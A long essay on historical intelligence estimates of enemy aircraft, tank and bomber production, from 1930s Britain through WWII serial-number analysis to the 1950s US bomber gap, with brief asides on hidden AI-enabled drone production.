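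Baldwin's forecast was less accurate. He said that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe a year later if Germany carried out its programme "without acceleration", but Germany adopted a new programme in January 1935, about five weeks after the speech. He had also based the forecast on the first stage of the German plan. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence policy, received the details of the second stage two days after he spoke.

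Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, finds that for most of the decade the Chiefs of Staff collected details from the services and the Centre but made little attempt to combine them.

### The estimates beside the German records

Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* reconstructs the intelligence that British leaders received on German rearmament and divides it into four phases. German secrecy hampered collection until 1935, and a calmer "honeymoon" followed. From the autumn of 1936 to the autumn of 1938, the estimates became very pessimistic. In the last year before the war, British officials became more confident, though without good reason. Broadly, they went from underestimating Germany to overestimating it.

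The numbers support this only in part. The HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft* gives German strength figures for September 1938 and September 1939, taken from Luftwaffe records. Overy's *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* (1984) gives a narrower count for September 1939. Estimates for the years from 1935 to mid-1938 are harder to check, since Richards knew of no surviving German strength return from between December 1934 and August 1938.

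Several estimates from outside the British government can also be compared with these records. Papers Past's *Nations' Air Forces* is a press survey from July 1938. Another Papers Past article, from June 1939, cites an Italian estimate of German strength at the time of the Munich conference in September 1938, which a newspaper close to Göring had reprinted with approval. *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram sent to President Roosevelt four days before the war, reports the French Air Ministry's view that Germany and Italy together had 6,500 first-line aircraft. Italy had about 1,500, which leaves about 5,000 for Germany.

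| Estimate or forecast | Aircraft | German strength |
|---|---|---|
| British Air Staff, June 1934 | 1,440 first-line by 1942 | 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft, September 1939 |
| Baldwin, November 1934 | 600–1,000 military | 565 of first-line types, end of 1934 |
| British Air Ministry, November 1934 | about 250 first-line | 146 in squadrons, end of 1934 |
| British Air Ministry, spring 1935 | 1,375 military | 1,888 in all, many of them trainers, March 1935 |
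| Press survey, July 1938 | 3,500 first-line | 2,999 without transports, September 1938 |
| Italian estimate for September 1938 | 3,000 first-line | 2,999 without transports, September 1938 |
| French Air Ministry, August 1939 | about 5,000 first-line | 3,579 without transports, September 1939 |

The least accurate estimate was the forecast for 1942, since Germany already had twice that number of aircraft in 1939. Estimates of what Germany already had were much better, usually within a factor of two, and the Italian one was almost exact. This may be because the source was German, since Göring's newspaper would have had little reason to praise a figure that made Germany look weak.

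Some of the remaining error comes from differences in which aircraft were counted. In September 1939 the Luftwaffe had 4,131 first-line aircraft including transports, 3,579 excluding them, and 2,893 combat aircraft that were fit to fly. An estimate of 3,500 would have been nearly right as a count without transports, but about a fifth too high as a count of combat aircraft fit to fly. Overy uses the lowest figure to dispute the claim by Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert that Churchill's long-range predictions had come true and that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft when the war began.

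Purves misdates Collier's squadron figures for the end of 1934 to the end of 1935, and infers from them that the Air Ministry's forecast for 1935 was slightly high. Figures for 1934 can't be used to check that forecast.

Estimates of monthly output varied more:

| Estimate | Aircraft per month | Actual output per month |
|---|---|---|
| French General Staff, late 1933 | 2,500 on a war footing | 31 on average in 1933 |
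| British Air Ministry, February 1934 | 60, rising to 600 within six months if needed | 164 on average in 1934, of which 70 were military types |
| Critics in Parliament and the press, spring 1935 | from 100 to more than 200 | probably over 200 |
| Commentators, March 1939 | 500–800 | about 700 in September 1939 |

The figures for 1939 come from Papers Past's *Strength in Air* and Purves. Some public estimates were well out of date. The period encyclopaedia *Wonders of World Aviation* cites observers who estimated that German factories built fewer than 200 aircraft a month in 1937. Germany had probably passed that rate two years earlier.

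In May 1939 the technical journal *Aircraft Engineering* complained in *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* that estimates of German capacity ranged from very cautious to ridiculous, usually "according to the temperament of the forecaster".

### Counting workers and parts

Published estimates of Germany's aircraft workforce were no more accurate. According to Weapons and Warfare, the industry had 59,600 workers on 1 April 1935. The Spectator's *Germany's Armed Strength* estimated 20,000 for that month, excluding suppliers. Critics in Parliament that May all gave figures of at least 100,000, and one estimate put 132,000 workers in a single factory.

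The Foreign Office did better by tracking growth. It estimated that the workforce had doubled between autumn 1933 and autumn 1934, then grown another 83 per cent by April 1935, a 3.7-fold increase overall. The actual increase was 3.5-fold between the start of 1934 and April 1935, nearly the same period. A count that misses many workers can still give the right growth rate, as long as it misses about the same share each time.

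Estimating aircraft output from the number of workers adds another error. In the spring of 1935 Germany employed about 300 aircraft workers for each aircraft it finished in a month. In January 1939 the Manawatu Standard (1939) quoted a figure of 400,000 workers, which at the 1935 ratio would mean more than 1,300 aircraft a month. Germany was making about 700 a month when the war began. The press may have exaggerated the workforce, but aircraft had also become much harder to build. In Britain, for example, metal monoplanes had replaced the wooden biplanes of 1934.

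Automation would make this ratio nearly useless. Orders for parts might be a better guide. In May 1935 Captain Balfour, a member of Parliament, described a single German order for 27,000 castings, enough for 3,000 aircraft engines. A robot factory needs castings too, but a builder that made its own would not have to order them.

### Capacity mistaken for output

The French estimated that German industry could build 2,500 aircraft a month on a war footing. They based the figure on German production in the First World War, when aircraft were simple, and Purves calls it completely irrelevant to the 1930s. British newspapers owned by Lord Rothermere repeated it for years.

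France had much better information at the same time. By May 1934 it held details of a German production programme for 1934 and 1935, which Wark takes as a sign that France had an excellent source in the German Air Ministry. The final version of the programme called for 4,021 aircraft over the two years, or 168 a month, and German factories made 164 a month in 1934. Germany's plan was a far better guide to its output than a calculation from its industrial potential, at least for the first year.

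Civil aircraft also complicated the estimates. Many German mail planes and airliners looked as if they could be converted into bombers, so observers added them to the total. The British Air Ministry thought that about 250 were usable. Captain Guest, a member of Parliament, put the number at 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 in July, and the Rothermere papers put it as high as 2,400. Interest in these conversions faded within a year or so, probably because the designs of military and civil aircraft were diverging.

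Estimates of the German army's size depended on which weapon the analyst counted. At the end of 1933 the French War Ministry believed that Germany had rifles and other small arms for 64 to 80 divisions, but artillery for only 21. Artillery, the scarcer of the two, was the better guide to how many full divisions Germany could field.

### First-line strength mistaken for total strength

In March 1935 Hitler told two British ministers, John Simon and Anthony Eden, that the German air force was already as strong as the RAF. German officials later explained that he meant first-line strength, which they put at 800 to 850 aircraft.

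Richards checks this claim with arithmetic. Germany had at most 584 operational aircraft in December 1934 and was making about 200 aircraft a month, including trainers and civil types. Even if all the new aircraft had been warplanes, Germany would have had fewer than 1,200 by March, and Richards puts the real number below 1,000. The RAF had at least 3,000, counting reserves. Germany could claim 800 in the first line only by putting almost all its warplanes there. The air minister, Lord Londonderry, made much the same argument in the House of Lords that May.

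The Cabinet believed Hitler anyway. Baldwin told Parliament that he had been "completely wrong" about the future rate of German production. Richards thinks this confession was unnecessary, because the November forecast had assumed no acceleration.

An observer could also get the total roughly right but its make-up wrong. An authority cited by The Spectator put the German air force at 1,630 aircraft in April 1935, not far from the actual 1,888 of a month earlier, but counted 1,000 of them as first-line and only 330 as trainers.

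### Assuming that Germany would do as Britain did

The British Air Staff expected Germany to expand its air force as Britain would, a way of thinking that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. It believed that a very rapid expansion would ruin the quality of the RAF by filling it with novices and old aircraft. In 1935 it expected Germany to reach 1,500 first-line aircraft in 1937 and then spend two years consolidating. It rejected higher forecasts because it thought Germany would lack the reserves, maintenance and trained men to support more aircraft.

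Germany kept expanding its air force. In January 1937 the Daily Telegraph estimated the German first line at 1,200 aircraft and understood that the Air Ministry's figure was very close, according to Papers Past. If that estimate was about right, the first line had grown two and a half times by September 1938.

British officials credited Germany with the reserves they thought an air force ought to have, a rule that Britain was not following either. Its expansion scheme of July 1934 put nearly everything into the first line and set aside just £1.2 million for reserves over five years. Officials hoped that announcing the larger force would deter Germany.

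The assumption was still reasonable in some ways. Baldwin told Parliament that it took a year to train a pilot and three to train a good mechanic, so Germany could build aircraft faster than it could put them to use. An observer of an AI-enabled surge could not count on the same delay, because if drones fly themselves and robots maintain them, they can be used much sooner after they are built.

### German display, and its opposite

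In March 1935 Hitler claimed that Germany had parity with Britain and said that his ultimate aim was only parity with France. Richards judges that the first statement exaggerated Germany's strength and the second understated its aims. An observer who discounted everything Hitler said by the same proportion would have underestimated those aims even more than one who believed him.

Britain responded to Hitler's bluff partly by rearming. The Cabinet wanted to expand the RAF faster than the Air Staff wanted, and in May 1935 it approved a home force of 1,512 aircraft by March 1937.

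Germany showed off its air force but kept strict secrecy about it. *The German Air Force* (1939), another article in *Aircraft Engineering*, noted that sending information about the air force out of Germany counted as a form of high treason, which made it hard to separate the probably true from the certainly false. Yet that same year, German authorities told the editor of an American aviation journal that they were making 800 aircraft a month. The real figure was about 700, so even official boasts could be useful evidence.

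### Politics in London

Some estimates never reached the people who needed them. In 1934 the Chief of the Air Staff, Edward Ellington, thought Germany could quickly build up to 2,000 aircraft in peacetime, and might be able to sustain that force in war within five years. Officials did not pass this opinion to the Cabinet because they considered it "unduly alarming". His estimate was a better guide to German air strength in 1939 than the forecast of 1,440 aircraft by 1942. Wark found that in November 1936 the Cabinet Secretary, Maurice Hankey, had the Industrial Intelligence Centre's estimate of German industrial strength removed from a planning paper on a possible war with Germany.

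Some officials also passed information to people outside the government. Vansittart told Churchill what he knew, and Ralph Wigram of the Foreign Office briefed journalists on the more worrying reports. Churchill and the press could then challenge the Air Ministry with some of the government's own intelligence, mixed with their guesses.

Purves contrasts these amateurs, who were obsessed with factories and civil aviation, with the professionals, who counted squadrons. The professionals were closer on the number of aircraft Germany had in 1934 and 1935, but by 1935 the Air Ministry had to admit that its amateur critics had a more realistic view of German production. Production capacity is probably more important to estimate during a fast build-up, because the number of aircraft lags behind it.

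### What London knew, and when

Purves concludes that the British government and public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament, and that official estimates were usually more accurate than those in Parliament or the press. Many of the government's files were still closed in 1966, so Purves relied on published documents, parliamentary debates, memoirs and three newspapers. These sources are enough to show that Germany never hid for long that it was rearming. At the start of 1933, more than two years before Göring announced the existence of the Luftwaffe, the Air Ministry already estimated that Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use.

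Identifying the aircraft was not much harder. By February 1934 the British could list 167 German fighters, 67 bombers and 42 general-purpose or reconnaissance aircraft, with 62 more fighters and bombers under construction. *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935 (AIR 20/32)*, an Air Ministry document in the National Archives, gives 234 military aircraft for the same month. That is exactly the combined number of fighters and bombers in the first count, so the two counts probably differ only in which aircraft they include.

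The number of German aircraft was harder to estimate because it kept changing. Baldwin's November 1934 estimate of existing aircraft was fairly accurate, but the forecast he made in the same speech was out of date after about five weeks.

Observers were also wrong about how far Germany would go. In 1934 few in Britain expected an unlimited arms race. Many thought Germany wanted equality with the other great powers and would run short of money before it could get much more. Germany did run short of foreign currency, but it kept rearming. Williamson Murray, in his history of the Luftwaffe on ibiblio, calls this shortage the most serious limit on German rearmament. In June 1938 Germany's fuel stocks covered only a quarter of what it needed for mobilization.

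Britain judged Germany's intentions with mixed success. In February 1934 a committee of senior officials and service chiefs named Germany the "ultimate potential enemy", and the army's General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. Both judgments were good. The Air Staff judged less well. As its worst case, it planned for a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack at the start of a war that would force Britain to surrender by breaking civilian morale. Collier writes that this idea owed more to speculation than to any evidence that Germany had such an attack in mind.

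The fear still helped Germany. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. In 1939, German intelligence officers argued that panic in London and Paris about air attack had contributed directly to that surrender, as Murray recounts in another chapter on ibiblio.

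## How the belligerents estimated each other's war production, 1939–45

When war began in September 1939, Britain lost its attachés in Berlin, and published sources became much less useful. In the first months, British planners complained that they had no accurate information about German aircraft output. They wanted this information partly because the kinds of weapons Germany was making might show what it planned to do next.

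The war is a good test of methods for estimating arms production. The Allies estimated the output of the same German tanks and aircraft in several ways, and these estimates can be checked against the production records they later captured from Albert Speer's armaments ministry.

### British arithmetic on German aircraft

The early estimates of German aircraft production were all too high. At the start of 1940, Time's *in the air figures* reported that Germany was aiming for 6,000 aircraft a month by September. An internal British estimate that summer put current output at about 1,250 a month. In July the air correspondent of the Sunday Times thought it was probably 1,800 (*Air Strength*, Papers Past). Germany built 10,247 aircraft in 1940 (Pinhorn, 2020, *Unrealistic expectations*), or about 854 a month. The internal estimate was nearly 50 per cent too high, and the newspaper's was more than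 double the true figure.

British estimates of the German air force's size were worse. In June 1940 the Air Ministry's intelligence branch credited Germany with 5,000 front-line aircraft and 7,000 in reserve. Cox's *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence* puts the real figures at about 2,000 and 1,000. His 2,000 is probably a narrow count, since the Luftwaffe had about 3,600 first-line aircraft, excluding transports, when the war began. The branch also calculated that German bombers could drop 4,800 tons on Britain in a day.

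On 5 July Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked how the figure of 4,800 tons had been reached. Group Captain Elmhirst, the head of the German section, explained that it was for the first day of an offensive by rested units, and assumed that 80 per cent of the bombers would fly with full loads, some of them twice. The paper sent to senior officials had left out these assumptions. By then Britain was reading some of the Luftwaffe radio traffic enciphered on Enigma machines, and Elmhirst used that evidence to cut the figure to 1,800 tons. Two senior air officers then said they had always thought the old figure too high.

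The estimate of German output did not come down with it. By December it had risen to 1,800 a month. Churchill, now prime minister, had two departments that disagreed. Air Intelligence estimated strength by identifying German units, and the Ministry of Economic Warfare estimated output by studying German industry. He spent four hours with officers from both and then wrote out a calculation to see whether their figures could both be true. It appears in an appendix to his war memoir *The Grand Alliance*, in the edition on Faded Page, and runs roughly as follows:

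1. Britain received about 1,400 aircraft a month, of which about 700 went to combat units. That was just enough to keep its first line at 2,100, so it was losing about a third of its first line every month.
2. Air Intelligence thought Germany had about 6,000 first-line aircraft on 1 May 1940. At the same rate of loss, Germany would have needed 2,000 new combat aircraft a month to stay level.
3. Germany was thought to be making about 1,500 aircraft a month, of which 1,100 were for combat.
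4. The German first line would therefore have shrunk by 900 in the first month, and would have been below 4,000 after four.

If Germany built 1,100 combat aircraft a month and lost a third of its force each month, it could sustain a front line of about 3,300 aircraft. Churchill concluded that the Ministry's output figure was too low to support a German force much above 3,000. Either the Ministry had missed nearly half of German production, or Air Intelligence was counting training units as front-line ones, or Germany had deliberately misled it.

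This kind of check needs no new information, and it can expose a contradiction between two estimates that each look sensible. It can't show which of them is wrong, or whether both are. In this case both were wrong, because the 1,500 a month in Churchill's calculation was itself about 75 per cent above the true average for 1940.

Churchill asked a judge, John Singleton, to examine the dispute over German air strength. After questioning both sides, Singleton reported in January 1941 that the German air force was stronger than the British by roughly four to three. Air Intelligence had been using a ratio of two and a half to one. Churchill wrote that the true ratio turned out to be nearer three to two, so Singleton's estimate was slightly low but much closer than Air Intelligence's.

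### Estimating a total from serial numbers

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and checks its results against Speer's records.

German factories stamped serial numbers on nearly everything to trace faulty parts and send the right spares. Suppose the factories number their tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures five, numbered 23, 61, 98, 140 and 185. The factories must have built at least 185 tanks, and they have probably built more, since the army is unlikely to have captured the newest one.

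The gaps between the numbers suggest how many more. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the argument. Below 185 there are 180 numbers that nobody has seen. They fall into five gaps, counting the stretch below 23, so the average gap is 36. If the gap above the highest number is about as long as the others, the total is 185 + 36 = 221. With $k$ captured tanks and a highest number $m$, the estimate is

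$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

There is also a more formal route to it. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, work out the highest number that a sample of $k$ tanks would contain on average if the true total were $N$. It is

$$\frac{k(N+1)}{k+1}$$

For 221 tanks and a sample of five, this comes to exactly 185. Replacing the average with the observed maximum and solving for $N$ gives the formula above. The formula gives sensible estimates for the smallest and largest possible samples. If the army has captured one tank, the formula roughly doubles its serial number, which amounts to guessing that the tank came from the middle of the series. If the army has captured every tank, the formula returns the number captured.

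An estimate from five tanks still has a wide margin of error. If the true total were 335, there would be a 5 per cent chance of drawing five numbers no higher than 185. With 20 captured tanks and the same maximum, the estimate falls to 193, and a true total of about 213 would give a 5 per cent chance of drawing 20 numbers no higher than 185.

The formula assumes that the serial numbers run without gaps from a known starting point, and that every tank is equally likely to end up in the sample. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, points out that the usual margin of error covers only chance variation in which tanks are sampled. If some tanks are more likely to be captured than others, the estimate can be wrong by much more than that margin.

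An unknown starting number is fairly easy to deal with. Clark and colleagues use the spread $s$ between the lowest and highest observed numbers, and estimate the total as

$$\hat{N} = s\left(1 + \frac{2}{k-1}\right) - 1$$

In the example the spread is 162, which gives 242 tanks instead of 221. The other assumptions gave the embassy's analysts more trouble.

### Tyres, tanks and the German records

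They started with tyres. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000, many of them from aircraft shot down over Britain. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year. The codes were meant to stop customers from seeing how old a tyre was, but some were not hard to break. Dunlop's letters for the twelve months spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" (*Arbeit* is German for work) backwards.

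Aircraft tyres made up about 15 per cent of production but almost 60 per cent of the markings in the sample, so the analysts treated aircraft and truck tyres separately. Each large maker's share of the sample matched its share of output as estimated from the serial numbers, which was good evidence that the sample was otherwise representative.

One Allied agency estimated that Germany produced 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. Other Allied agencies had put the figure at between 900,000 and 1.2 million. German records show an average of 186,100 a month for that year.

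Tank production was harder to estimate because of how Germany numbered its tanks. An official body gave each manufacturer blocks of numbers, and a new model always started at the next round hundred, which left the rest of the previous hundred unused. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of them from captured log books and repair records, and noticed that the last two digits were more often low than high. Of the Mark II tanks, 42 per cent had endings in the first quarter of a hundred and only 10 per cent in the last. If Germany had used every number in that first quarter, it had used only about 60 per cent of the numbers overall, and anyone who assumed the series was continuous would have overestimated the number of tanks by about two-thirds.

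Ruggles and Brodie give estimates of monthly tank production for three dates:

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times the actual figures. The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for June 1940, when German output was small, and within 10 per cent for the other two dates.

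The table makes the serial-number method look more timely than it was. Analysts produced the serial-number figures in 1943 or later, so their estimate for June 1940 came about three years late. The conventional figures, all from a single document of August 1942, were also partly retrospective. The delay in the serial-number estimates shrank as captured material came in faster. By January 1945 the analysts knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks Germany had made in November 1944.

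Ruggles and Brodie write that the conventional estimates failed because some analysts projected German output from pre-war figures, assuming it would grow as British or American output had, while others counted German divisions and assumed that each had its full equipment. Agents and prisoners also supplied so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for any figure, so they relied on what seemed reasonable. After the German victories of 1939 and 1940, very large numbers seemed reasonable. The accepted total for all German tanks built was about 40,000, but the serial numbers indicated no more than 14,000.

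### Wheels from two tanks

Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied commanders heard rumours that Germany was making Panthers in large numbers. British and American analysts had two to examine. One, from the Russian front, dated from about March 1943, and the other from February 1944. (Ruggles and Brodie say that the second came from Sicily, but the Allies had finished taking Sicily six months before Germany built it, so mainland Italy is likelier.)

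A Panther had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre bore the number of its mould. All 48 tyres on the older tank came from one plant, and their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, each appearing several times, so the plant evidently had nine moulds. The newer tank's tyres came from three companies. One company's highest mould number was 77, and the gaps between its numbers averaged about three, so it probably had about 80 moulds.

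British tyre makers told the analysts how many wheels a mould could produce. The analysts subtracted an allowance for spares and calculated that Germany could be assembling 270 Panther tanks a month by February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

The result is impressive for a sample of two tanks, but the analysts had measured capacity to make wheels, which matched tank output only because the wheel plants were running near full capacity.

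Markings could also give a clue to stocks. Germany stamped each round of ammunition with its exact date of assembly. Prisoners had spoken of shortages, and if those were general, captured rounds should have been recently made. For most types they were not, so Germany had plenty of ammunition in its supply system, and the shortages turned out to be local and caused by transport.

### Where the numbers misled

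The serial-number method failed badly on the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of finished bombs was too complicated to interpret from the available sample, so the analysts used numbers on components. From these they estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because the assembly plants had run short of sheet metal while the component makers kept producing. The analysts could see that Germany was launching far fewer than 18,000 bombs, but they found no explanation for the gap during the war.

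The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when it had actually made 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were test rockets, which were numbered in a separate series and never landed in England or Belgium, where the Allies collected fragments. Later estimates, based on at most 25 rockets, were all within 17 per cent of the true figure.

The error most relevant to a large hidden programme seems to be the underestimate of assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis). The estimates missed 71 per cent of production in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943. Collectors in the field preferred tanks and sent in no markings for many types of assault gun, so there was no sample from which to estimate those types. A separate estimate, based on the guns themselves, gave about the right level, but the analysts did not adopt it.

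A builder could also deliberately defeat the serial-number method. After 1940 Germany replaced manufacturers' names on tanks with three-letter codes. The Krupp works at Magdeburg reused its old plates, filing off its name and stamping the code in its place. Germany kept the serial numbers because repair depots needed them. A modern factory could give each drone a random number and keep the true sequence in a database, at almost no cost. Cook's *Military intelligence from serial numbers* reports that the method backfired on the United States in the 1950s, when it tried to count Soviet bombers.

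A more basic limit is that the Allies got their sample of markings from equipment captured or wrecked in combat. Investigators still read the markings on wrecked drones, but if a builder stored its whole output in warehouses until the day of an attack, they would have no wrecks to examine before then.

### What Germany thought Britain could build

German intelligence made the opposite mistake and underestimated a surge in British aircraft production that was already under way. In 1939 Josef Schmid, the head of Luftwaffe intelligence, produced a survey of Britain called Study Blue. According to Pinhorn, its main sources were published maps and handbooks, British newspapers, and a book on British industry that Schmid's office had ordered from a London bookshop. In May of that year Schmid predicted that Britain and France would not catch up with German air expansion within one to two years.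 In 1940 Britain built 15,049 aircraft, nearly 50% more than Germany.

On 16 July 1940, as the Battle of Britain was starting, Schmid's department wrote a new assessment, which ibiblio's *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* reprints. The department put British production at 180 to 300 fighters a month and expected it to fall because of bombing, raw-material problems and disruption from an ongoing reorganisation. It thought American deliveries would make no important difference before 1941.

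British factories in fact averaged between 450 and 500 fighters a month from July to September, according to Cox. Output had begun to climb in April. In mid-May, according to the British official history on ibiblio, the new Ministry of Aircraft Production decided to concentrate all effort on five types of aircraft already being produced in quantity, including the Hurricane and the Spitfire. Schmid's range might have been about right for the spring, but after three months of rapid growth it was too low.

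The low production figure then fed into German calculations of how many fighters Britain had left. Such a calculation starts with an initial stock, adds new aircraft and subtracts losses:

| | German figure | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| British fighters, mid-July 1940 | 900 | about 700 |
| New fighters per month | 180–300 | 450–500 |
| British aircraft destroyed, 12–19 August | 644 | 141 |

The starting figure was too high, which should have made the Germans cautious, but the other two errors made Britain look weaker and compounded over the weeks. Schmid also knew nothing of the Civilian Repair Organization, which was returning many damaged aircraft to service. By early September Göring insisted that Britain was down to its last 150 fighters. At a conference that month one air fleet commander, Albert Kesselring, said that RAF Fighter Command no longer existed, while another, Hugo Sperrle,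 said it had 1,000 aircraft. Kesselring's view prevailed, and the Luftwaffe switched its attacks from the fighter airfields to London, which gave Fighter Command time to repair the airfields.

British airmen exaggerated their victories too. Between 8 and 16 August they claimed to have destroyed 501 German aircraft, but the Germans actually lost 283. Fighter Command was already conserving its aircraft, so overestimating the enemy's strength did it little harm. The Germans underestimated British strength, which encouraged them to think that one more push would be enough.

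Part of the difference between the two services was how they treated unwelcome figures. British air intelligence was a separate directorate, and people such as Lindemann could demand to see how it reached its figures. Schmid's department came under the operations staff, and he had a reputation for adjusting reports to please Göring. When General Hellmuth Felmy, who commanded an air fleet, wrote a report on the Luftwaffe's weaknesses soon after the war began, Göring attacked it and Hitler had him removed. An analyst who had correctly estimated 450 fighters a month would have had some reason not to report it.

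### Soviet factories and American targets

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, German army intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 10,000 tanks. They had about 23,000, though many were old or out of repair. A year later, in a secretly recorded conversation, Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone mad who had said a state could field 35,000 tanks.

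German planners expected that taking the western Soviet Union would cripple its arms industry. Between July and November 1941, the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 large plants east, many of them to the Urals, beyond the reach of the German army and most of its reconnaissance. Soviet tank output rose from about 6,600 in 1941 to about 24,500 in 1942.

Some German officers had a fair idea of Soviet tank output. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff until September 1942, recalled after the war that an officer had read Hitler a report that year putting Soviet output of front-line tanks at 1,200 a month or more. Hitler flew into a rage and forbade the officer to continue. Soviet factories made about 1,250 medium and heavy tanks a month in 1942, so the estimate was very good if it left out light tanks.

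The United States hid much less. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt publicly asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. In January 1942, a month after entering the war, he announced targets of 60,000 for that year and 125,000 for 1943. British planners had been using much lower figures, and the official history on ibiblio describes the new American objectives as far above all earlier estimates.

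In a speech in October 1942, Göring admitted that Americans were good at making cars, radios and razor blades, but he called their armament figures a bluff. American factories built about 48,000 aircraft in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943, while Germany built about 15,500 and 25,000. Roosevelt's targets exceeded American output by about 25 per cent in 1942 and 45 per cent in 1943, but a German analyst who believed them would still have been much closer to the truth than one who assumed that America would build no more than Germany.

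Roosevelt's targets were open to doubt, because he had an obvious interest in frightening Germany, as Hitler had in frightening Britain in 1935, and no country had ever built aircraft on that scale. But Germany also had independent evidence. In testimony held by Harvard Law School, a senior Luftwaffe officer, apparently its inspector general, Erhard Milch, said that he had known roughly what Britain was producing. He said he also knew what Britain was getting from the United States, because Germany had captured France, which had been buying American aircraft too. He recalled advising Göring that the Luftwaffe could not keep up its attack on England while fighting in the east, and Göring replying that it could do both.

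## How the United States estimated Soviet weapons production

The best wartime estimates relied on captured equipment, but after 1945 the United States had no Soviet bombers or missiles to take apart. Soviet police watched the few foreigners who could travel, and for most of the 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no well-placed agents in the Soviet missile programme. So American analysts had to work from glimpses of aircraft, the size of factories, and their ideas about what the Soviet Union needed.

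Their conclusions went into National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgements of the US intelligence agencies. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote. Raymond Garthoff, a writer on Soviet affairs and former US ambassador, compares dozens of these estimates with what the Soviet Union later fielded. His chapter appears in Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays published by the CIA. His comparison is a weaker check than the one against Speer's records, because many of the "actual" Soviet figures come from later and better American intelligence, not from Soviet files.

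### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow saw at least 12, and perhaps 20, new jet bombers rehearsing for the May Day parade. The United States called the bomber the Bison. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets would not fly all their Bisons, and estimated that they had built 25 to 40. At another display in July 1955, the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then nine more, and the Air Force again roughly doubled the number seen to estimate the total. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it.

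The displays seemed to support a forecast that the Air Force was making by another route:

1. All Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow. German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War showed its size, and attachés could see any extensions from outside.
2. Analysts worked out how many bombers a plant of that size could make if it used its floor space efficiently.
3. They raised the figure over time using a "learning curve", which American aircraft companies had devised to predict how fast production improves with practice.
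4. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts, and that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached its peak.

The last two steps affect the estimate most. A common rule of thumb in aircraft factories was that the labour per aircraft fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. If the 10th bomber took 100,000 hours of work, the 80th would take about 51,000, so the same workforce could build bombers nearly twice as fast. A second shift could double output again, and so could a second plant. No attaché had seen evidence for any of these assumptions, which together multiply the estimate almost eightfold.

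In 1956, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. Garthoff puts the forecasts of 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers for mid-air refueling.

The forecast was also partly circular. American targeting studies had concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the important targets in the United States. Analysts who believed the Soviets were aiming for that many had little reason to question assumptions that led to the same number.

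The challenge came from CIA economists under Edward Proctor, who had obtained the bomber data to estimate Soviet military spending. They studied the tail numbers on photographs that attachés had taken outside the plant. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten, but these numbers suggested batches of five. Other markings showed when the plant had built each aircraft. The time between numbers 24 and 31 was about the same as the time between 22 and 24, which makes sense if number 30 came straight after 24.

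The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. But if the Bisons had been built in batches of ten, half of them would have had serial numbers ending in 5 to 9. The chance that ten aircraft photographed at random would include none of these was only about one in a thousand. Cook's article on serial numbers attributes the Americans' mistake about Soviet bombers to those numbers, but in Kaplan's account the numbers were how the mistake was discovered.

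The two histories disagree about what ended the bomber gap. Garthoff credits the CIA, which analyzed the aircraft plants using photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Kaplan thinks the dispute was deadlocked until the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Air Force could then argue that the Soviets had switched to missiles, which let it drop its bomber forecast without giving up its view of Soviet aims.

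While analysts were overestimating the heavy bombers, they underestimated the medium bombers, which could reach Europe but needed refuelling to strike the United States and return. They expected the medium bomber force to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They also expected the Soviets to build hundreds of tankers to extend the bombers' range. One forecast was 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviets built about 70. American planners cared most about attacks on the United States and assumed that Soviet planners did too.

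### The missile gap

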